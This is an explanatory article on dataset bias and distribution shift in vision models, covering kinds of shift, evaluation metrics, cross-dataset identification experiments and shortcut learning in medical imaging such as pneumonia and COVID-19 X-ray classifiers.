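# Dataset Bias and the Failure of Vision Models on New Streets, Sensors and Hospitals

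## What dataset bias and distribution shift mean

Dataset bias, in machine learning, is a systematic difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. Computer vision offers clear examples because images vary with the camera, the light, the place and the person who chose what to record. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, an invited talk at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, Kate Saenko said that a pedestrian detector trained on pictures of people on the sidewalk could fail on jaywalkers, and that a medical classifier could fail on images from a new sensor or a new hospital. Saenko also argued that no finite dataset can contain every variation in the world, so some mismatch is always present.

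Saenko, a Boston University computer scientist, had encountered a real case as a doctoral student, which she described to the data scientist Sanjay Arora in *When good models go bad*. The aim was to build a mobile robot that could fetch, or at least recognise, a cup of coffee. She trained object recognisers on product photographs from Amazon.com. They did well on other Amazon photographs but failed badly on pictures the robot took in the laboratory.

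In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) tested this in a controlled experiment. They gathered images of 31 kinds of object, including mugs, staplers and desk chairs, from Amazon listings, a digital SLR camera and a cheap webcam whose sensor resembled those on robots of the time. The Amazon pictures show products under studio lighting, usually from a standard angle, while the webcam pictures are small and noisy, with distorted colours. One classifier was right 54% of the time on images from its own source and 20% of the time on images from a new one. Another fell from 61% to 19%. A simpler method, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, fell from 33% on Amazon images to 3% on webcam images, no better than random guessing among 31 categories. All three classifiers used hand-designed image features, so these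 figures are a poor guide to how present models perform. The experiment's design, training on one source of images and testing on another, has lasted better.

### How training works, and what a test set measures

A vision model is a function f that takes an image x and returns a prediction. To fit it, engineers collect n images with correct labels y and choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training then looks for the version of f with the lowest average loss on those images, a quantity that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call the empirical risk:

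R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes R̂ the share of training images that the model gets wrong. Neural networks need a smoother loss, usually one that rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The training program computes this loss on a small batch of images, adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the step many thousands of times. Apart from the choice of model and loss, only the collected images and their labels guide this process.

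A model can reach a low training error by memorising, so engineers usually set aside a random part of the collection and test on that. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf set out the standard conditions: every example is drawn independently from the same joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of image and label occurs, and this distribution does not change. If these conditions hold, the error on held-out images is a fair and precise estimate of the error on all future images. An error of 5% measured on 10,000 test images has a margin of roughly half a percentage point either way.

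In use, however, the images may follow a different distribution. The labelled training data come from pₛ(x, y), and the data the model receives after release come from pₜ(x, y). A random split of the labelled data produces two samples from pₛ, so the test error estimates the error under pₛ. A bigger test set makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about how pₜ differs.

A held-out test can understate how often a model will fail in a new place. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, and 5% of the pedestrians in the collected images appear at night. A held-out test on those images gives a miss rate of 3.4%. In a city where half the pedestrians are out at night, the same detector misses 16%.

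In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier on each of six public image collections to pick out images containing cars, then tested each classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images with cars above images without. The mean score was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different collections. Each collection is the test set equally often in both averages, so the drop cannot come from some collections being harder than others. Torralba and Efros noted that a drop of this size would move the top method in a leading competition at the time to near the bottom.

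Distribution shift can change how models rank as well as how they score. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting landmines on the ground from drones and ground robots, the detectors ranked differently on images like the training set than on images from changed conditions, and larger versions of a detector were not always more robust. A team that chooses a model by its score on images from the same source as the training data may therefore choose the wrong one. Developers of automated vehicles address part of this problem by declaring an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which a system may drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that any performance claim should include such a specification, because a result applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

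### Domains and the kinds of shift

A domain is a source of images with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera model or one city. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model goes to work. Distribution shift means any difference between the two joint distributions, pₛ(x, y) ≠ pₜ(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the literature full of competing names for this and proposed definitions built on the two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

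p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes which images occur, and p(y) describes how common each class is. The term p(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given image, and p(x | y) describes what images in each class look like.

**Covariate shift** changes which images appear, p(x), but not how a given image should be labeled, p(y | x). Saenko's *What you saw is not what you get* (2019) describes a network that labels every part of a street scene, trained on the Cityscapes dataset and run on dashcam footage from San Francisco. In a tunnel, the network labeled parts of the scene as tree and building, and Saenko suggested that Cityscapes might contain no tunnels. If so, the tunnel was also out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything the training distribution would produce. In hospitals, covariate shift usually comes from a different scanner or imaging protocol,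 as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024). This changes the image's contrast but not whether it shows a fracture.

Covariate shift does harm even though the correct answer for each image doesn't change. It would not affect a model that was right on every possible image, but training only rewards right answers on images drawn from pₛ. On other images, the model's output is a by-product of whatever fitted the training set.

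**Label shift** changes p(y) but not p(x | y). A detector that classifies image patches as "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian" undergoes label shift when the car leaves a shopping street for a motorway, because pedestrians become rare but look the same as before. The share of chest X-rays that show pneumonia likewise differs between regions and over time. Label shift changes how likely an ambiguous image is to belong to each class. If a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, a patient with that shadow has about a 31% chance of pneumonia where 10% of patients have the disease, and an 80% chance where half of them do. A model fitted in one of these places will systematically overestimate or underestimate the probability of pneumonia in the other.

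**Concept shift** changes p(y | x), so the same image gets a different label. Annotators in one city may label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, while annotators in another may label the same person as a cyclist. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a form of retinal damage, from 0 to 4, and Roschewitz and colleagues treat grade 2 and above as needing referral. A clinic that refers patients from grade 1 would label some of the same photographs differently. Improving how the model handles images would not help, because the difference comes from the referral rule.

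Researchers do not fully agree on these names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the class, as in credit card fraud. They exclude medical diagnosis because the disease causes the symptoms. Under their definitions, a new scanner that changes how a given disease looks would count as concept shift. Researchers in medical imaging generally call this covariate shift, a usage that distinguishes a change of equipment from a change in the definition of the disease.

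These kinds of shift can also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too simple for many practical tasks. A new hospital, for example, can easily have both a different scanner and sicker patients. The mixture matters because the remedies differ. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a light correction of the model's outputs often deals with a change in prevalence, but if the scanner is the cause, the same correction can make the model's probabilities much worse. Making the images from different scanners look alike helps with the scanner change but does nothing about prevalence.

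Unlabelled images from the target domain are not always enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Under label shift, the new images are a mixture of the old classes in new proportions. If no such mixture fits, something other than prevalence has changed. If one does fit, covariate shift could have produced exactly the same images, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be separated without target labels. At least some images from the new site must therefore be labelled. This is a problem for domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model to a target domain, often without any labels from it.

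### Measuring the errors

Most classifiers return a score, and an image counts as a positive finding if its score is above a decision threshold. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 images, 100 of which show the disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Plain accuracy is 89%, but a model that never flags anything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives 85% for the model in the table and 50% for the model that flags nothing. With more than two classes, it is the average of the sensitivities for each class. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review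 of skin imaging, cites the 2019 International Skin Imaging Collaboration challenge, in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on a familiar kind of data and 58.8% on a set built to reflect the variety of clinical practice.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. To evaluate a model independently of the threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three patients with the disease score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient with the disease scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If a new scanner then halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a model with a threshold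 of 0.6 would go from flagging two of the three sick patients to flagging none. A study that reported only AUROC would not show this failure.

Pedestrian detectors need slightly different measures. A detector draws boxes on an image, and a person counts as found if a box overlaps their annotated position closely enough. The miss rate is the share of people the detector fails to find, or one minus the sensitivity. If the first row of the table held pedestrians, the miss rate would be 20%. Specificity has no natural counterpart because an image contains practically unlimited places without a pedestrian, so researchers report the number of false alarms per image alongside the miss rate.

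### Other things people call bias

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) distinguishes social bias, the everyday sense of unfairness, from unrepresentative data. Its example is a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the visual world. Socially biased data can also be representative. If the doctors at a hospital have long under-diagnosed a disease in women, their records may match the hospital's future data very closely. A model trained on those records would repeat the error, which would be counted as correct on a held-out test.

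A model can also be biased. Saenko told Arora that an algorithm can amplify a bias even when the dataset is relatively fair. She used "bias" broadly, to describe any model that is accurate for one value of an attribute and inaccurate for another, such as day and night or light and dark skin. Training a model to minimize average error can cause this bias. If 5% of images are taken at night, both in training and in use, the dataset is not biased, but a model of limited capacity may still lower its average loss most by focusing on daytime images.

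The meanings overlap when a dataset lacks images of particular groups of people. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes how Daneshjou and colleagues tested skin-disease models on a diverse set of clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. The models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on targeted images narrowed the gap, which suggests that the original training data were at least partly responsible. Including equal numbers of patients from each group would not be enough to close the gap, because lesion types, disease prevalence and the standard of confirmation also matter.

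## Why every finite dataset leaves things out

Because no finite dataset can contain every variation, Saenko concluded that every dataset is biased in some way. Whether that follows depends on the definition of "biased", and Hoiem gives several in *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a lecture from a machine learning course. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it would miss the true value even with infinitely many samples, so having a finite dataset is not enough to make an estimate biased. Under another definition, data are biased if the training distribution is more limited than the one in deployment, or different from it. Any finite dataset is more limited than the world, so Saenko is right under this definition. But the definition covers both datasets that are only incomplete and datasets that are skewed, and these need different remedies.

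Suppose a company could draw its training frames at random from everything its cars' cameras will record. Most possible scenes would be missing, but no kind of scene would be systematically too rare or too common. If 20% of deployment frames show night, the share in a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.4. But suppose the company's drivers record mostly during office hours, so only 5% of their frames show night. Collecting a hundred times as many frames on the same schedule would still leave the share near 5%.

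### What a random sample misses

If a street scene is described by ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and road type, with four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If all of them were equally common, a random million frames would include about 61% of them, and the next frame would have a 39% chance of showing a new one. Seeing every combination at least once would take about 15 million frames on average. Real scenes are much less evenly distributed, with a few common combinations filling most frames and a long tail of rare ones.

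A model may still work on a combination of conditions that its dataset lacks. A detector that has learned to find pedestrians in daytime rain and on dry nights may also find them on a rainy night. But there are too many combinations to check every one in advance.

Rare events are a more serious gap. If jaywalkers appear in 1 of every 10,000 frames, a random set of 10,000 frames contains one such frame on average, but the chance that it contains none is

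(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

With 30,000 frames, the chance of having no jaywalkers in the dataset falls to about 5%. With 100,000 it is negligible, but a detector would still have only about ten jaywalker frames to learn from. These figures assume the frames are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in under six minutes, and those frames mostly show the same few people.

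Testing has the same problem. Suppose a detector completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore still about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which the detector will operate.

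### How bias gets in

Training sets are rarely random samples of the images a model will see in deployment. Torralba and Efros described several ways that the collection process skews a dataset. Selection bias comes from where people look for images, since a keyword search returns only particular kinds of picture. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. In an image search for "mug", for example, almost every mug had its handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators give the same kind of thing different labels, such as "grass" and "lawn".

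The fourth kind, negative set bias, concerns the images that do not show the object, called negatives. If every boat in a dataset is on water and no other image contains water, a classifier can find the boats by finding the water. Torralba and Efros measured how much the negatives matter by training car detectors on six collections and testing each on cars from its own collection and background from all six. Average precision dropped by 16% to 20% for three of the collections, which suggests that the detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar background for cars. Precision did not drop for ImageNet, whose negatives are more varied.

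Filtering adds its own bias. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) compared three very large web collections in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. DataComp's images, which its creators chose for their resemblance to those in ImageNet, contain the fewest different objects on average, perhaps because ImageNet pictures tend to centre on one thing. YFCC, which comes entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, leans towards outdoor scenes and people doing things together. Photographers also tended to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land in a large set of captioned web images that Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied in *Invisible Shortcuts*.

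Even a perfect random sample goes out of date. Street images from 2015 contain practically no rental e-scooters, however carefully someone sampled them.

More data from the same source leaves all these biases in place, but it can still reduce the harm they do. If 5% of a million training frames show night, the model has 50,000 night frames, which may be plenty even though the share is wrong. If the source contains no tunnels, more frames from it won't add any. Torralba and Efros measured how many examples from one collection it takes to match one from another. For detecting cars in the PASCAL collection, examples from Caltech-101 didn't help at all, and an example from LabelMe helped as much as 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so replacing 1,000 PASCAL examples would take about 3,800 from LabelMe.

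### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros pointed out that measuring a dataset's bias directly would mean comparing it with the visual world, which would have to be represented by another dataset that might also be biased. They therefore compared datasets with one another, in a test they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset an image came from, then tested it on new images. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

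Image collections can be easy to tell apart when some hold street scenes and others single objects. But even on images cropped to show only cars, a classifier named the right collection out of five 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

Cross-dataset losses were also large when detectors had to locate objects rather than pick out images with cars. Mean average precision fell from 72.4% within a collection to 44.8% across collections for cars, and from 71.1% to 45.6% for people. Results for individual pairs are harder to interpret because some collections are easier than others. A car detector trained on PASCAL lost almost nothing on average when it moved to the other five collections, because PASCAL was hard and moving to easier images hid most of the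 loss. On PASCAL's own test images, that detector scored 62.1%, while detectors trained elsewhere averaged 34.6%. The detection tests were also small, with 10 positive examples in each of 20 runs.

Researchers responded with far larger and more varied collections. Liu and He repeated the test on three of them: YFCC, with 100 million Flickr images; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from a general crawl of the web. They trained a modern network on a million images from each. It classified new images by source with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine learning background averaged 45.4%, though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. A network with only about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

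Liu and He extended the test to all 20 possible groups of three from six collections. Accuracy was above 62% for every group and above 80% for 16 of them. The other four were the groups that contained both DataComp and LAION, which were built from the same web crawl.

Memorising the training images would not help the network classify new ones, and its accuracy on new images rose with more training data. Without any random alteration of the images, accuracy rose from 43.2% with 10,000 training images per collection to 76.8% with a million. As a control, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random subsets of YFCC. With few images, the network learned the training set perfectly but was right on only about 33% of new images, no better than guessing. With 100,000 images per subset, it could not even learn the training set.

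This control separates incompleteness from bias. Each random subset of YFCC leaves out nearly all of the world, and each leaves out different images, but the subsets have no consistent difference between them that a network could detect. YFCC, CC and DataComp differ from one another consistently, and making them bigger has not removed the difference.

### What gives a dataset away

The network could have reached 84.7% by detecting the content of the pictures or traces left by compressing and resizing the files. To find out, Liu and He blurred the training and test images, added noise, changed the colours and lowered the resolution. Accuracy mostly stayed between 75% and 81%, though it fell to 68.4% for images of 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network relied on more than low-level traces.

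Zeng and colleagues then stripped the images down to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long written description | 66.1% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
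| Guessing | 33.3% |

The most telling result came from written descriptions that another model generated from the images. The descriptions contain no pixels, yet a classifier using them identified the source twice as often as guessing would. Average colour also helped identify the source, partly because YFCC images are darker than the others.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks can tell the three collections apart mostly because of image size. The collections hold images of different sizes, and engineers resize them all before training, which leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them to networks trained to identify an image's dataset. Of 1,000 textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels,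 a size typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC. Shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it removes some of the traces, and doing so cut accuracy on real images from 84–87% to 68–72%.

To measure content alone, they took image features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and sorted the images into three groups without using their sources. Even with the best possible matching of groups to datasets, only 47% of images landed in the group matched to their own dataset. The correctly grouped images were mostly people, interiors and clothing for CC, product-style pictures for DataComp, and outdoor scenes for YFCC.

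The texture experiment is convincing evidence that the networks used size, but the 47% is probably too low as a measure of content. This kind of sorting follows whatever varies most among the images, so it can miss a real difference in something less prominent, such as a plain white background. Resizing traces also seem unlikely to explain the 66% that Zeng and colleagues got from written descriptions, except to the extent that blurry images get vaguer descriptions. The contents of these collections do differ, but by less than 84.7% suggests.

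Chest X-ray collections are even easier to tell apart. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used four public collections, three from the United States and one from Spain. They gave all the images the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the corners where text markers usually appear. A network still identified the right collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shuffling patches of each image barely changed the accuracy, but shuffling every pixel reduced it to 63%. Dack and Dai attribute the result to brightness and fine texture and consider anatomical structure largely irrelevant. Their claim about anatomy seems too strong, because organ outlines alone gave 89% accuracy. Each lung fills about 16–17% of the image in the Spanish collection and 12–14% in the others, so framing or the patients may differ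 as well. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect identification of the same four collections, and adds scanner hardware and imaging protocols to the possible causes.

### Why a detectable difference may be harmless

Suppose a classifier is given one image, equally likely to come from the source or the target domain, and must predict which domain it came from. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of images. The best possible classifier is then correct with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 50% if the domains are identical and 100% if they do not overlap.

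Now let M be the set of images that a diagnostic model gets wrong. Under covariate shift, moving to the target changes the model's error rate by

pₜ(M) − pₛ(M)

This change is at most d, so the average error hardly changes when d is small. When d is close to 1, the error may rise a lot or not at all, depending on whether the new images fall inside M. For example, if a new scanner prints a faint mark on every image, a classifier can tell its images from the old ones perfectly, but a diagnostic model that ignores the mark is no less accurate.

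*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes the same argument about models for tabular data and gives four real cases. In each, standard detection methods easily distinguished the new data from the old, with an AUROC of at least 0.9, but accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points.

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a pretrained model that looks for tumours in small patches of tissue, using images from five hospitals. Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. All four of their shift measures clearly distinguished both of these hospitals from the reference. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, even though one of the measures put the second hospital about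 twice as far from the reference as the first.

Detectable differences between collections can still matter for training. Liu and He trained networks on each of their six collections to recognise differently altered copies of the same image, then compared the losses. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. Training on DataComp instead of LAION raised the loss on LAION only from 1.779 to 1.801, while training on YFCC raised it to 2.764. LAION and DataComp, the two collections that were hardest to tell apart, were therefore nearly interchangeable for training by this measure, though it does not directly measure performance on a task like finding pedestrians.

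Whether a trace does harm depends largely on how strongly it correlates with the labels. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed a million-image training set with 22 different JPEG settings and varied how strongly the setting correlated with the object's label. A weak correlation did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, but accuracy fell further as the correlation grew, because the network increasingly relied on compression to identify objects. Similarly, a network can use traces of a hospital's scanner as a false sign of disease if that hospital supplied most of the images of sick patients.

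*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, which requires more than detecting a change in the images. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests a check that takes little work, in which someone labels the new images that look least like the old ones and sees how well the model does on them. This will catch some harmful shifts, but the most unfamiliar images are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

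Two domains can also be almost impossible to tell apart and still differ in ways that affect safety. Suppose jaywalkers appear in 1 of 1,000 frames in a new city, instead of 1 of 10,000, and nothing else changes. The best possible classifier could name the city from a single frame only 50.05% of the time. Yet a detector that misses half of all jaywalkers would miss ten times as many per frame in the new city.

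## Models that recognise the source instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in other data. In medical imaging, shortcuts are often traces that let a network recognise which hospital an image came from.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a team pools X-rays from 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. The disease rate is 30% at hospital A, which treats sicker people, and 2% at hospital B.

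| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 |

Training favours any feature that lowers the average loss. The usual loss for a yes-or-no diagnosis is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A model that cannot tell any two patients apart does best by predicting the pooled rate of 16% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.440. If it learns to recognise the hospital and predicts 30% at A and 2% at B, the loss falls to 0.354, almost a fifth lower, although the model still has no information about anyone's lungs. Learning signs of disease also lowers the loss, and a network will often learn both these signs and the hospital's marker. But the marker looks much the same on every image from that hospital, while pneumonia can be faint and varied, so the marker may be easier to learn.

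The AUROC also rewards this model. There are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. In 294,000 of these pairs the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 14,000 pairs it is the other way round and the model is wrong. In the other 229,600 both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score, and a tie counts as half:

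AUROC = (294,000 + 229,600/2) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76

Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For any two hospitals, a model that only recognises the source and scores A higher has

AUROC = ½ + ½ × [P(A | sick) − P(A | healthy)]

which reaches 1 when all the sick patients come from A and all the healthy ones from B.

A model that uses the hospital to predict disease is correct by the standard of its training data. In the earlier pneumonia example, a shadow four times as common in sick patients means a 63% chance of disease at hospital A and an 8% chance at B, so a model that gives these two answers is right at both. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe this as the normal result of unconstrained training, which fits the predictions for each group to that group's own disease rate. The model becomes unreliable at a third hospital,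 where its prediction for the same shadow may depend on whether the images look more like A's or B's.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. They trained networks of the same kind on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each network's AUROC on images it had not trained on.

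| Training images | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both looks much better than the others if one reads only the pooled column. Yet on each hospital separately it did about as well as the network trained there alone, so its advantage came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Zech and colleagues also scored a trivial model that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It reached 0.861 on the pooled test. (The formula above gives 0.86 from the overall rates.)

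Of the three networks, the one trained on pooled data scored highest in Indiana, though Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. Its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 there therefore does not mean that pooling hurt the model. Pooling made the test misleading, because the model scored higher on the pooled data than it would at any single hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it scored 0.849 on the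 pooled test and 0.683 in Indiana. The rise in the pooled score is much larger than chance would explain. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap, but all four unbalanced sets gave lower scores there than the balanced set.

The images contained many clues to their source. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right were especially useful but not necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

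### COVID-19 and the worst case

In 2020 many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. In this extreme case of the formula, a model can score a perfect AUROC by recognising the collection. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) reproduced the approach with 408 positive images from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and negatives from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

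Networks trained on a second dataset also did well on test images from that dataset and badly on images from other sources. The dataset had seemed safer because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region, but the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from only one, and the two collections covered different years.

DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of poor results in a new place. Simpler models had the same problem. The original models still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so concept shift is an unlikely explanation.

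They then edited the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and cut them almost 300-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds. These edits used individual images, so they show that the networks could rely on markers and positioning, but not how often they did.

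DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance was lost in the new hospitals, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both places, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much these shortcuts contributed. DeGrave said in a University of Washington article (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

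### Traces of a single machine

Hospitals differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a network has learned. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to the imaging device. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Their disease dataset covered 295 people at one German hospital, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The hospital had used two devices of the same commercial model.

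Broken sensors and electrical noise left visible streaks and rings in the images. After Bender and colleagues corrected for these, a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a patch 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98 using all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 using one.

They then trained disease classifiers on subsets of the data in which the device and the disease were correlated to different degrees, measured by a coefficient φ that is 0 for no correlation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. Classifiers trained at φ = 0 worked about equally well on both devices. At φ = −0.5, the classifier did well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and it tended to call people sick on one device and healthy on the other. With a perfect correlation, its predictions depended entirely on the device. The bias was already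 evident when φ had a magnitude of 0.25. In the two-hospital example above, φ is about 0.38.

The classifiers were this sensitive partly because the device was much easier to recognise than the disease, which they detected with an AUROC of only about 0.77. They might rely less on the device if the disease were more obvious. The two devices were also different versions of the same model, and identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

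### Traces in vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested whether such models keep information about where an image came from. They froze each model's image encoder, the part that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and found that a simple linear classifier trained on those numbers could identify the source.

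Bouaziz and colleagues used the folders in which images were stored as a weak stand-in for hospitals, because their test collection, OpenI, has no hospital labels. A folder may reflect the hospital, the equipment or just how someone organised the files, so they call the result source-proxy leakage and make no claim about identifying hospitals. They also tried to remove the source information. The method that removed the most also harmed disease classification the most, while a gentler one removed less and did less harm. The drop in classification performance could mean that the models had been using the source to predict disease, or that removing it also damaged useful features.

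*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. When the researchers asked a large model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was one of the concepts it relied on most. This concept covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

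### Tests for shortcuts

The simplest check is to compute the AUROC within each site and compare it with the pooled figure. The within-site AUROC compares only patients from the same hospital, so it would expose the two-hospital model. But the check needs enough sick patients at each site, and hospital B has only 20. It can also miss a shortcut in a model that has learned real signs of disease as well. If the model adds the same amount to every score at hospital A, the AUROC within A stays the same, though a decision threshold may fail.

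Shortcuts can also exist inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network identified the department correctly in all 6,254 test images. Testing at an outside hospital helps detect shortcuts peculiar to one place, but not those common everywhere, such as the wires and leads.

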